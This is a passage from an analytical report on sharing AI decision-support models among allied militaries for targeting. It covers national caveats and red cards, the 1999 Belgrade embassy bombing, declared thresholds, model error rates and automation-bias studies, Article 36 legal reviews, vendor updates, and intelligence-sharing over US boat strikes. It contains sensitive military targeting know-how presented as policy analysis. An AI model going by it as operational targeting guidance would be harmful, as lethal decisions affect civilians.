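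NATO's usual compromise is the national caveat, a limit that a country places on what its own forces may do under the common plan. For example, a government can vote for an operation and still bar its pilots from attacking bridges. It reports the caveat to NATO so that commanders can give the mission to another country's forces. But allies can also differ in ways that formal caveats don't cover. They may agree to attack members of an armed group without specifying how sure they must be that a particular man belongs to it. Coalition staffs therefore often draw up a matrix of each country's position on the issues they expect to arise, as they did in Iraq.

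Red card holders apply national limits to individual strikes. Suppose the plan is for C's aircraft to attack the warehouse while B's drone guides the bomb. The coalition commander and the red card holders from B and C usually consider the target at the same time, and a national lawyer advises each red card holder. Either red card holder can keep their own country's forces out of the strike. To decide properly, they need the imagery and intelligence used to identify the target. During the strike, C's aircrew must comply with both C's rules of engagement and the coalition's.

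Goddard describes red cards for states whose equipment or personnel may carry out the mission. It is doubtful whether a borrowed AI model counts as equipment in this sense. The answer determines whether A has a say over all of the strikes its software proposes or none of them.

Keeping a veto also makes it harder to deny responsibility for a strike. In *Jaloud* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of Dutch troops in Iraq to the Netherlands even though they worked under a British headquarters, partly because the countries supporting the operation had kept their own rules on the use of force. In the Srebrenica cases, the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the fact that the government could have prevented the conduct if it had known in time. A court that followed this reasoning could treat C's unused red card as evidence that C controlled its aircraft.

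A state can also keep a strike off the coalition's list and fly it with its own aircraft, on its own authority. Its partners then cannot use a red card to block it. Their responsibility depends on whether their data, bases or software contributed to the strike, because coalition membership alone does not make them responsible for one another's acts.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO's air war against Yugoslavia put these methods under strain, because 19 governments with different interests had to keep supporting it. GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the alliance began with only about 50 approved targets, mostly air defences, which it expected to strike within two days. The campaign lasted 78 days. Allied governments worried about harm to Yugoslav civilians, the cost of rebuilding the country and public opinion at home, so they wanted to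 review fixed targets individually. Because NATO works by consensus, a reluctant government had considerable power to hold a target back. At first the alliance approved no targets in downtown Belgrade.

American commanders disliked this. One said he would have immediately destroyed the bridges over the Danube and hit five or six headquarters in the capital. Because approvals arrived sporadically, planners could not strike related targets together. Even at the end of the war, commanders could approve fixed targets themselves only if the targets were military and the estimated collateral damage was low. Many American participants believed that the restrictions lengthened the campaign, caused more damage to Yugoslavia and put allied forces at greater risk. They may have been right, but their belief cannot be tested because the campaign was never fought without the restrictions. GAO also observed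 that the alliance had stayed united, perhaps because of the restrictions.

On the night of 7 May, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA ‘Nominated’ Target NATO Mistakenly Hit* reported that the CIA had proposed the target and that senior American and NATO planners had reviewed and approved it. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that it was the only target the CIA selected in the campaign.

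The CIA's director explained the mistake to Congress that July in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999). He said his officers had a street address for the headquarters but no coordinates, and none of their three maps showed the building. One officer estimated its position with a land-navigation technique that gives only approximate locations, and chose a building about 300 metres from the headquarters. The CIA reviewed the target at three meetings, but nobody asked how he had found it. The file contained no warning, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed that the location was accurate. They checked the coordinates against an analyst's database entry for the same target, which Tenet called circular. The search for protected buildings nearby also failed, because every database that listed the embassy gave its old address, about four miles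 away. American officials had visited the new embassy, and some of Tenet's staff knew where it was, but nobody consulted them.

An intelligence officer who had heard of the target by chance telephoned the American task force in Naples on 4 May to say that the headquarters was probably a block away. That evening he found evidence for this, but he left for training before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's target list. By the time he called Naples again and reached a different officer, the aircraft was already on its way. The people in Europe understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target.

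Allied review offers little protection against an error like this one, where the target was mislabeled. A government that receives a file on a procurement headquarters considers whether it objects to bombing a procurement headquarters, so its decision to veto depends on the label being correct.

### When software applies the caveats

CSET would like software to take over the caveat spreadsheets. The software could compare every target with every restriction in moments, and would probably catch restrictions that a tired officer overlooks. But somebody would first have to translate each caveat into a rule that the software can run.

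If B bars its drones from supporting attacks "near schools", an engineer might set the distance at 100 metres, use one particular map of schools and switch the rule off at night. B's red card holder used to make those choices one target at a time and could explain them afterwards. Now the engineer makes them for every target at once, perhaps months earlier and in another country. Mistakes are also harder to notice. A rule that is too loose lets targets reach the commander looking as though B had cleared them, while one that is too strict may keep targets off the screen, so nobody knows to ask about them. A rule also depends on correct information about the target. A rule against bombing embassies would not have saved the one in Belgrade, because the target file described a different building.

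JAPCC's plan for hundreds of strikes a day also depends on commanders delegating their authority in advance. At 300 strikes a day, a red card holder working around the clock would have less than five minutes for each. Shortly after stepping down as NATO's legal adviser in 2020, Hill warned in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* that allies might see such speed as a way of evading the alliance's governing council and its consensus rule.

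CSET judges that the main obstacles to using these systems in coalitions are political and bureaucratic. Members distrust one another and the technology, and some governments face criticism at home for buying from American companies such as Palantir. Such a government may not want the vendor's engineers to encode its caveats. It would then need its own engineers with access to the shared system.

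### Declaring thresholds in advance

Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes that states declare their thresholds for permitting lethal action, in machine-readable form, before they connect their systems. The shared system would apply the strictest declared threshold by default and log which one it had applied at the moment of action. Coalition exercises would include cases in which the thresholds conflict. His companion article in Global Security Review, *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), adds a common, tested procedure for halting any member's system.

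Oktenli is mainly concerned with autonomous weapons. In his example, one ally requires a person to authorise each attack, another lets machines attack within an approved area, and a third treats the same attack as self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. He argues that a commander cannot resolve the conflict because the machines act before the commander has time to decide. His argument is less convincing for a decision support system, where an officer still approves the strike. But the officer needs to know whose limits the software has already applied to the target list.

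He also names three candidates for responsibility after a disputed strike: the state whose platform carried it out, the state whose sensors prompted it, and the commander whose network configuration set the threshold. Including the commander is useful because the default legal rules do not single out the person who configured the network. He omits the state that supplied the model.

Suppose A, B and C declare the following limits, all of them invented:

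| Limit | A | B | C | Shared system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths above which the capital must decide | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1, from B |
| Oldest acceptable imagery | 6 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 6 hours, from A |
| Independent sources needed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2, from C |

Staff then propose three targets. The first, a radar site, has two sources and no expected civilian deaths, but the imagery is 20 hours old, so it meets B's and C's limits and fails A's. The second, a command post, has fresh imagery and two sources, which satisfies A and C, but the estimate is three civilian deaths, so B's capital would have to decide. The third, an ammunition dump, has fresh imagery and no expected civilian deaths but only one source, so it meets A's and B's limits and fails C's. Each state on its own would have cleared two of the three targets, but the shared system clears none.

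The combined rule is therefore stricter than any member's own rule, and it becomes stricter as members join. If each state's limits allow 80 per cent of targets, independently of the other states' limits, three states together allow 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, and ten allow 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Real limits overlap, so the actual shares would be higher.

A block can be temporary. If the screen shows that A's imagery limit stopped the attack on the radar site, staff can send a drone to look again. The log might record that the system held the attack on the command post at 14:05 under B's limit, that officials in B's capital agreed to it at 14:50 and that C's aircraft carried it out at 15:10. An investigator could then see what each state had accepted. Staff could rehearse this delay in an exercise, with the command post directing artillery fire at C's troops, and learn how long officials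 in B's capital take to answer.

In the warehouse case, the three-week-old footage would have failed all three imagery limits if the software had kept its date. The Belgrade target might have passed, because satellite pictures showed no flags or seals, the damage assessment found no sensitive buildings nearby, and a badly designed system could have counted the target file and the database as independent sources.

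### Where the strictest rule causes trouble

Under Oktenli's default, the most cautious member can hold up all the others. The partners could instead apply only the limits of the states that contribute to a particular strike, as red cards already do, but in a shared system this may not exclude many states' limits. If A's model ranks every target and B's drone footage is part of every file, A and B contribute to every strike. C could ask for a target list without B's data, but its officers cannot forget what they have already seen. The partners would have to decide how large a contribution must be to give a state a veto.

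A more permissive member may respond by striking outside the system. The United States supplied about 70 per cent of the aircraft over Kosovo, and a country with that share of a coalition's forces can usually mount a strike without help. Suppose the system blocks the command post and C bombs it an hour later on its own authority, using coordinates copied from the shared file. B's limit has then changed only who formally authorised the strike. An agreement could forbid members to export data on a blocked target, but this would be hard to enforce against the ally the others depend on. Requiring C to notify its partners of every strike it makes outside the system is more realistic. After the first notice, B would know how C uses its footage and could decide whether to keep supplying it.

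Declared thresholds also carry a security risk. The Global Security Review article recommends that allies publish profiles of their rules, but warns that adversaries will exploit visible differences between them. An enemy who learned B's civilian-harm limit could place a command post where the estimated harm from a strike would always exceed it. Partners would have to share the numbers with each other but keep them from the enemy and the public, which would make it harder for a parliament to check them.

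Many limits have no strictest version. One state may allow an attack on a factory only at night, when the workers have gone home, and another only in daylight, when a drone can see who is there. Applying both limits would rule out the attack, even if either would be reasonable alone. Proportionality is harder to encode, because three expected civilian deaths might be excessive for a store of rifles and acceptable for a missile about to launch at a city. A threshold is safest when it triggers review by a person. If staff come to treat every target below the thresholds as approved, they will no longer be making the judgement that the law requires of them.

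Some national limits come from policy rather than law. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that under British targeting doctrine the legal adviser considers whether "we" could lawfully strike a target, and the policy adviser considers whether "we" should. A lawful strike can still anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement, lose the cooperation of local people or split the coalition. No fixed rule settles the policy question, and the answer can change within a day. The early ban on targets in downtown Belgrade was a policy judgement, because the allies wanted to avoid appearing to wage war on the Yugoslav people.

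A legal limit and a political one can look identical in a database, but a minister can waive the political one by telephone and cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. Each declared threshold should therefore include its reason and the office, if any, that may waive it. Summers wants allied governments to agree, before they fully integrate the systems, which judgements must stay with people. Whether a strike is wise seems a good candidate, because the political consequences often fall on an ally other than the one whose aircraft attacks.

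### What NATO's principles leave to be agreed

NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in defence in its 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. The strategy describes them as a baseline and does not change existing national obligations. In its revised strategy, NATO keeps the principles and promises standards, assessment templates and a network for testing. Neither document establishes whose threshold applies when members' thresholds differ.

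The principles are most useful as a list of subjects on which partners still need to agree terms. For example, they require "clear human responsibility" but do not specify which person or country is responsible. Traceability requires methods of review, so partners must also agree who holds the records. Governability requires the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, without specifying who may switch off one that three states share.

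Shared vocabulary can hide these gaps. Before NATO adopted its principles, Hill noticed that allies' national strategies used similar words, but doubted that the allies would apply them the same way to a specific military use. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* adds that coalition members often discover their disagreements once fighting starts, and recommends testing AI systems under realistic coalition conditions. In July 2026, the German Marshall Fund (2026) was still calling for a baseline standard for specific military uses.

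For a shared decision support system, a working agreement would need at least these terms:

1. Which strikes each state's limits cover, and whether lending a model or supplying one video feed among many is enough to give a state a say.
2. Who may change a threshold. A named office in each country should be able to tighten its limits at once. Loosening them should take a second signature and notice to the partners.
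3. Who turns caveats into software rules. The state that issued the caveat should test the rule on sample targets and approve the result, and nobody else should be able to edit it alone.
4. What happens after a block, including whom to call, how long to wait and whether silence means refusal.
5. Who can halt the system or an approved strike, and through which channel. In the warehouse case, B's drone operator would have needed this power when the children appeared in the yard.
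6. What members must disclose about strikes they carry out separately, and whether they may use shared data for them.
7. Who keeps the logs. At least two states should hold identical copies showing the limits in force, the model version, the evidence on the officer's screen and any override. A state under suspicion should never have the only copy.
8. Who investigates a suspected mistake, how soon, and with what access to each partner's people and records. The same clause can point to the terms for sharing the cost of compensation.
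9. Who hears about a model update. Every state whose limits depend on the model's output should receive notice, with revised documentation, before the new version goes into use.

The last term is easy to neglect because an update can loosen a limit without changing any declared number. Suppose the partners consider only buildings that A's model scores at 0.9 or higher. In the old version, 95 of every 100 such buildings were military. A then retrains the model to find more targets, and the figure falls to 85. The threshold is still 0.9, but the share of wrong labels has tripled, and B and C have accepted the extra risk without knowing it.

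## Testing and accepting another country's model

A warning about an update helps only a state that knew how the old version behaved. C may not know, because A trained the model on its own data and tested it for its own purposes. Major General Paul Lynch, who directs intelligence policy at NATO, described the problem at a conference in Denver in May 2026. In his scenario, reported in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, two allies each train a model on their own imagery, with their own labelling conventions and analytical priorities. They then send a NATO commander contradictory intelligence reports. Lynch asked which one the commander should use, and "on what basis, with what confidence". He wants allies to agree on how to train and document models, how to attribute their outputs, and which confidence thresholds are good enough for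 operations.

### What the commander would need to know

Suppose A's model labels the warehouse a weapons store, while a model built by a fourth ally, State D, labels it a civilian building. The commander, or more realistically a staff specialist, should find out which images each model was trained on. If A's came mostly from desert bases and D's from towns like this one, D's label deserves more weight. Blanchard and Bruun warn that AI systems tend to fail in settings they were not designed for, sometimes in ways that users can barely notice. Useful documentation would therefore list the places, seasons, dates and sensors used to collect the training images, and the number of examples of each kind of building.

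Comparing the labelling conventions may show that the two reports don't conflict. A's labellers might have marked a "weapons store" wherever armed men had unloaded crates, while D's used that label only where they could see munitions. Both models could then be right by their own definitions. Also, if A's labellers had no category for shelters and no "unknown" option, A's model has to classify a shelter as something else.

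Confidence scores are just as hard to compare. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if the developers have checked that about nine in ten items with that score are correct, and only in conditions like those of the test. The two states may also have set different thresholds. If A reports every building that scores above 0.6 and D reports only those above 0.9, a building that scores 0.7 on both models will appear only in A's report.

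The documentation should also state the conditions under which the test results hold, such as the image resolution, the time of day and the maximum age of the imagery. Software can enforce some of these. According to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, NATO's Maven team can tag an image that a country has marked "not for targeting" so that it never appears in the targeting workflow. NATO could use similar tags to stop a model from running on images unlike those in its tests. Every report should also include the model's version number, because results from two versions of one model can differ as much as results from two countries' models.

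Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to act as the law expects of a reasonable commander. But an officer will not read a technical file while approving strikes, so somebody has to reduce it to a line or two on the screen. The most useful information to include would be how often the model is wrong in places like the target area.

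### Why a good test score can mislead

That figure is harder to obtain than it sounds. In an invented example, a town has 1,000 buildings, 20 of which are weapons stores. A's model finds 90 per cent of the stores and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other buildings. It therefore flags 18 stores and 49 other buildings, so only 27 per cent of the 67 flagged buildings are weapons stores.

A could still describe the model as 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies 949 of the 1,000 buildings correctly. By that measure, software that never flagged anything would score higher, at 98 per cent. A could also have tested the model on 500 weapons stores and 500 other buildings. The model would have flagged 450 stores and 25 other buildings, so 95 per cent of its flags would have been right. That share is lower in the town because weapons stores are much rarer there than in the test. C therefore needs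 both error rates (the share of stores missed and the share of other buildings wrongly flagged) and its own estimate of how common weapons stores are where it is fighting.

With those figures, the commander in Lynch's scenario could begin to answer his question. Suppose D's model has the same error rates as A's and makes its mistakes independently. On average, the two models would both flag about 16 of the stores and two or three of the other buildings, so a building flagged by both would be a weapons store 87 per cent of the time. A building flagged only by A's model would be a weapons store less than 4 per cent of the time. If D's model doesn't flag the building, the commander should then treat that as a strong reason to hold off and look again.

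The calculation depends heavily on the two models making independent errors. If both states trained their models on the same commercial satellite images, the models may well misidentify the same roofs, and their agreement would be weak evidence. If they made identical mistakes, agreement would add no evidence and the figure would stay at 27 per cent. The commander may also not know whose model was used for a report. Lynch said that commercial data mostly reaches NATO through "exceptions and workarounds", and a company may already have processed the images with its own AI.

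### What "a human checked it" adds

Governments often answer doubts about a model by saying that a person reviews its output. How much that review helps depends on the reviewer's evidence. Suppose two equally conscientious reviewers each wrongly discard 10 per cent of the true flags. One has independent evidence, such as a new drone flight or a reliable informant, and removes 80 per cent of the false flags. The other has only the old imagery that the model used and removes just 20 per cent, because a building that the model wrongly flagged as a weapons store often looks like one to a person too.

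| | Weapons stores on the list | Other buildings on the list | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| After review with independent evidence | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |
| After review of the same old imagery | 16.2 | 39.2 | 29% |

The fractions are averages over many such towns. In both cases, C's government could truthfully say that a human had checked every target, but the check hardly improved the list when it relied on the old imagery. Even after the better review, about ten buildings on the list, more than a third, were not weapons stores, so C would need further evidence before attacking any building on it.

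A partner told that "a human checked it" should therefore ask what evidence the reviewer had that the model lacked, and how many flags the reviewer rejected. The reviewer with independent evidence rejects about 41 of the 67 flags, and the one with old imagery rejects about 12. Roughly three in four flags are wrong, so 12 rejections are far too few. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that the review was good, because rejecting 41 flags at random would leave the share of correct ones unchanged at 27 per cent. The coalition could test its reviewers by secretly adding flags for buildings whose use it already knows.

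Reviewing the flagged buildings will not reveal the two weapons stores that the model missed. The same limitation is more dangerous when software sorts information about civilians. If it ranks the aid agency's message about the shelter so low that nobody opens it, the reviewer never learns there was a doubt to resolve. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the triage trap. It blames institutions for rewarding speed and apparent certainty, so the software narrows the options before a commander knows there was a choice to make.

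### How far people defer to a machine

The reviewers' success rates above are invented. Experiments with real people have produced conflicting results, and two recent studies of military personnel support the common fear of blind deference less than one might expect.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, the law lecturer Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a replica of a real decision support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments. The 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part showed "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", or reluctance to rely on the software, according to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information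 came from human intelligence officers, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. This difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. He found no automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study.

A reviewer who distrusts the machine may approve fewer strikes by rejecting good and bad recommendations alike, without getting better at recognising the wrong ones. Extra detail can help or harm, depending on where it comes from. Three sharp images of the warehouse may reassure an officer even if they are all three weeks old.

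In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. In 2025 they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a series of aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with ten seconds or less for each. The cadets then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These rates appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

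In the same study, Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret. They count a failure to switch as a rejection and acknowledge that some people may have been confident in their first answer. They may also have counted every easier trial with AI advice, since the design would then produce close to the number of trials they report, 516 for the cadets. In that case, the 45 per cent would include trials in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

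A more useful result for coalitions is that cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human or machine made no significant difference. Because Kahn and colleagues had assigned right and wrong advice at random, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. They see the cadets' greater trust in it as well calibrated, which it would be in ordinary life but was not here. C's officers might similarly rely more on A's model because A calls it well tested, even if A tested it on the wrong kind of buildings.

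Medical studies give more reason to worry. For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, then reduced its accuracy in four stages from 90 per cent to zero. The participants' own accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. Only six mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, although more said so when asked directly whether anything had changed.

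Half of the participants had to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, a common proposal for keeping reviewers independent. This didn't help, and in the last stage the group did worse than the other, with 52 per cent against 65. Their unaided judgements stayed about as good throughout, so some of them had the right answer and changed it after seeing the AI's. The study was small and the AI's decline was unusually steep, but participants worked in a quiet room and could replay each recording, which targeting staff often won't be able to do.

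*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers one explanation for the conflicting results. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas several of the others paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. Soldiers who take targeting seriously might therefore resist bad advice better than the average volunteer. But experts can be misled too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 82.3 per cent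 when it was right.

People are also less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so takes extra effort, according to an experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A targeting screen that lets staff accept a label with one click but requires a written justification to reject it would therefore push them towards acceptance. Warnings may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that telling people about the risk of mistakes reduced a biased AI's influence in simulated diagnosis tasks. Telling staff that about three in four flags are wrong in this town would probably warn them better than telling them the model is 95 per cent accurate.

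Too much distrust of a system can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this. Training officers only to doubt the machine would not have prevented the shootdown.

### The legal review of new weapons

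If C cannot rely on reviewers to catch a model's faults, it has to look for them before using the model. It can do this during the review of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which applies to states that acquire a weapon as well as those that develop one. C's lawyers must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances", so they can approve a system with conditions. For example, they might allow A's model to suggest where to send a drone but forbid an attack on any building that the model alone has identified.

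Few states conduct their own reviews. The ICRC (2016) knew of only 15 to 20 that did, out of 174 parties to the protocol, and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, still puts the number below 20. The United States and Israel are not parties, though both review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. If A is the United States and C a European ally, C may therefore be bound by treaty to review the model even though A, which supplied it, was not.

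Nobody has settled whether Article 36 covers decision support systems at all. Blanchard and Bruun report the ICRC's view that it covers those built into weapon platforms, as means of warfare, and those that influence how forces use weapons, as methods. Trabucco and Larsen set out four tests proposed by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska:

1. Could the system make it harder for the state to comply with humanitarian law?
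2. Is it integral to military decisions?
3. Does it supply intelligence that commanders can act on, rather than just display information?
4. Is it meant to contribute, directly or indirectly, to harm or damage on the battlefield?

A model that picks out buildings for attack would meet all four. Trabucco and Larsen reply that the testing a military does when it buys a system can deal with many of these concerns, and that states could add a legal check designed for software that is not a weapon.

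Their suggestion works best when C is buying something. If A lends the model for free in the middle of an operation, there may be no purchase and so no purchasing tests. Acceptance testing also tends to measure whether a product meets its specification, and a model can do that even if no officer could lawfully rely on it for a particular task. Buchan bases a review on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions instead, which he argues requires a state to check new weapons and methods before its forces use them. This check is narrower than an Article 36 review, but it avoids the argument over who has ratified the protocol.

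C can use A's test results, but it should not simply adopt A's legal conclusion. Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, reads Article 36 as placing the duty to review weapons on each state party. The ICRC reports that many states nevertheless rely on manufacturers' information and on reviews by others, but points out that states have different obligations and interpret shared ones differently. C may also intend to use the model differently from A, and the ICRC's legal casebook notes that a weapon can pass review for one use and fail for another.

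Buchan argues that lawyers need not be engineers to review the model properly, but they must understand how the developers trained it and what the tests showed, which may mean questioning the manufacturer. He doubts that a commander and a legal adviser in the field could do this for a complex AI system. Even the developers can't always explain why a neural network gave a particular answer.

A may also refuse to hand over classified test results. C could instead take several hundred images to a laboratory in A, all of buildings whose use C has confirmed. A would run the model on them without showing C how it works, and C would take home the two error rates. Smaller allies could share the cost of the test and still write separate legal opinions. If A refuses such a test too, C's lawyers have little to review, and C should restrict the model to tasks where a mistake cannot lead directly to an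 attack.

A completed review does not settle how far an officer may rely on the model. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires compliance with Article 36, but according to The Cove, Australian doctrine does not yet set the standard for a soldier who acts on an AI-derived recommendation.

### Why security accreditation is not an accuracy test

A partner might mistake a security accreditation for proof that the model works. CSET reports that NATO's Maven gained this accreditation within a year, with the initial stage taking six months. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, told SIGNAL Media that full accreditation authorises NATO to use the system for everything, including missions and exercises.

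Security accreditation checks whether a system protects classified data and can safely run on a classified network. It does not measure how often the label "weapons store" is right. The invented model whose flags are wrong 73 per cent of the time could pass if it leaked nothing. Accrediting the platform also does not show that the models NATO later runs on it are accurate. SIGNAL Media reports more than 10,000 users but gives no error rate for any model.

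The people who test a model's accuracy should not work for its developer. They need images from the area of operations, or somewhere much like it, and reliable knowledge of what each building was. Finding the buildings is probably the hardest part, because a coalition seldom has many confirmed weapons stores available for testing at the start of a war. It may have to begin with a small test and widen it as inspectors or ground troops confirm what was inside more buildings.

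The gap is more pressing for commercial models, because their developers built them mainly for civilian customers. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such models may not have been tested enough for security and reliability before the military adopted them. Its example is Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir has reportedly integrated into Maven.

### When the vendor changes the model

C's test results apply only to the version it tested. Several companies, including the platform's maker, the model's developer and the firm that prepares the satellite images, may be able to change what appears on the officer's screen. Without changing the model itself, the vendor might sharpen images differently before the model processes them, lower a threshold, or rewrite the standing instructions that a large language model receives with each question.

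David says that NATO controls all revisions and updates to its Maven system. Fiona Bradley of Palantir says that the alliance owns and runs the software. If so, Palantir needs NATO's consent to replace a model, whereas a company running the model on its own servers could replace it overnight. But the power to refuse an update is useful only if NATO can tell a good update from a bad one. Trabucco and Larsen warn that armed forces that depend on proprietary "black box" models have trouble seeing how those models work. Such a buyer has to trust the vendor's release notes or test the new version itself.

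Few participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study noticed a change for the worse, so it would be unwise to rely on users to do so. C could instead test each new version, before accepting it, on a fixed set of images hidden from the vendor so that nobody can tune the model to them. The set has to be large. Suppose an update raises the share of civilian buildings wrongly flagged from 5 to 8 per cent. In the town of 1,000 buildings, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 27 to 19 per cent. A test on 100 civilian buildings would produce, on average, eight false flags instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance. With 2,000 civilian buildings, it would produce an average of 160 instead of 100, and C could be confident that the model had got worse.

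C should also repeat the test on recent images even when the software hasn't changed. If the enemy moves its weapons out of warehouses and into schools or farm buildings, the same model can become much less reliable within weeks.

Not every update needs a new legal review. Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* uses cyber weapons, which also change after their first review, as a guide to when a learning system should be reviewed again. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues for building legal checks into every stage of a system's life. A workable rule for C might be to allow a security patch if the results on the test images stay the same, but to require the lawyers' approval for retraining, a new category of target or a new use. The contract should require the vendor to keep the old version available so that C can return to it if the new one performs poorly.

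A vendor can also withdraw a model, or its government can force it to. CSET finds that allies already worried about the reliability of American suppliers have grown more worried since the US government took action against Anthropic. If C lost A's model during an operation, its commanders would be under pressure to accept any available replacement, even an untested one. C would be safer if it had already tested a second model and rehearsed working through the target list without any model.

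## Deciding what to share and when to stop

The government that lent a model can withdraw it, and a sensor state can stop sending pictures. If they keep helping, A and B can attach conditions, ask C for assurances or limit the help to defence. They have to choose before they know how C will use what they send, and a court may later ask what they knew at the time.

### Intelligence for the boat strikes

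For years, Britain helped the United States find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. It usually sent the intelligence to a multinational task force in Florida, and the US Coast Guard stopped the boats, detained the crews and seized the drugs. In September 2025, American forces began destroying such boats with people still on board. On 11 November, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing this intelligence because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit (Bertrand, 2025, *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report "false" without explaining why. Downing Street did not deny it, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*.

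Britain's information had not changed, but the United States had switched from arresting boat crews to killing them, and a boat's position is equally useful for both. The use of a model can change in the same way if A lends it to show C where to send patrols and C starts using it to choose targets.

Other governments chose differently. Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025) reported that Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence for the strikes. Colombia's president ordered his security forces to suspend dealings with American agencies until the attacks stopped. Mexico announced an arrangement for its navy to intercept boats near its coast so that American forces would have no reason to attack them.

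The Dutch services had a broader worry. In April 2025 they were still sharing data with their American counterparts, but by October the heads of the civilian and military services had told the newspaper Volkskrant that they shared less and worked more closely with European partners. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) linked their caution to what they described as President Trump's increasingly autocratic course. Two Democrats in Congress, Himes and Castro (2025), wrote to the director of national intelligence that the cuts included intelligence on Russia, and quoted the Dutch military intelligence chief as saying, "Sometimes we don't share things anymore." Colombia had named the event that would end its suspension, but a general loss of trust has no obvious end point. As Just Security points out, a complete break is still unlikely because European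 services depend heavily on American technology and collection.

The American government says that it is in an armed conflict with the drug cartels and that the people killed in its strikes were "unlawful combatants". Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* argues instead that the cartels' violence against the United States is neither intense nor organised enough to count as an armed conflict, so human rights law applies and allows killing only as a last resort. The Coast Guard's record of stopping boats without destroying them shows that the United States had an alternative. By the time of the article, the United States had killed 83 people in 20 strikes and announced more. A supplier could therefore hardly claim ignorance of how its intelligence would be used, and according to the article, even diplomatic assurances would probably not reduce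 its legal risk enough.

If that reading of the law is right, the conclusion follows easily, because the partner announced what it was doing and kept doing it. Suppliers of targeting software will rarely have such clear evidence, because an officer who bombs a shelter by mistake does not warn them beforehand.

### Conditions and assurances

Sharing without conditions is the quickest choice. *Workshop on Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations* (Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2018) summarises a meeting of officials, academics and other experts in Nottingham, where participants explained that NATO sets no prerequisites for sharing and leaves legal review to each member. Free sharing also spares B from guessing what C needs, and the report about families in the warehouse would have reached C. But B loses track of its material. Participants also noted that analysts who combine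 reports from several countries often remove or blur the details of the sources. C's officer may then not realise that part of a file came from B, and so cannot respect a limit that B placed on it.

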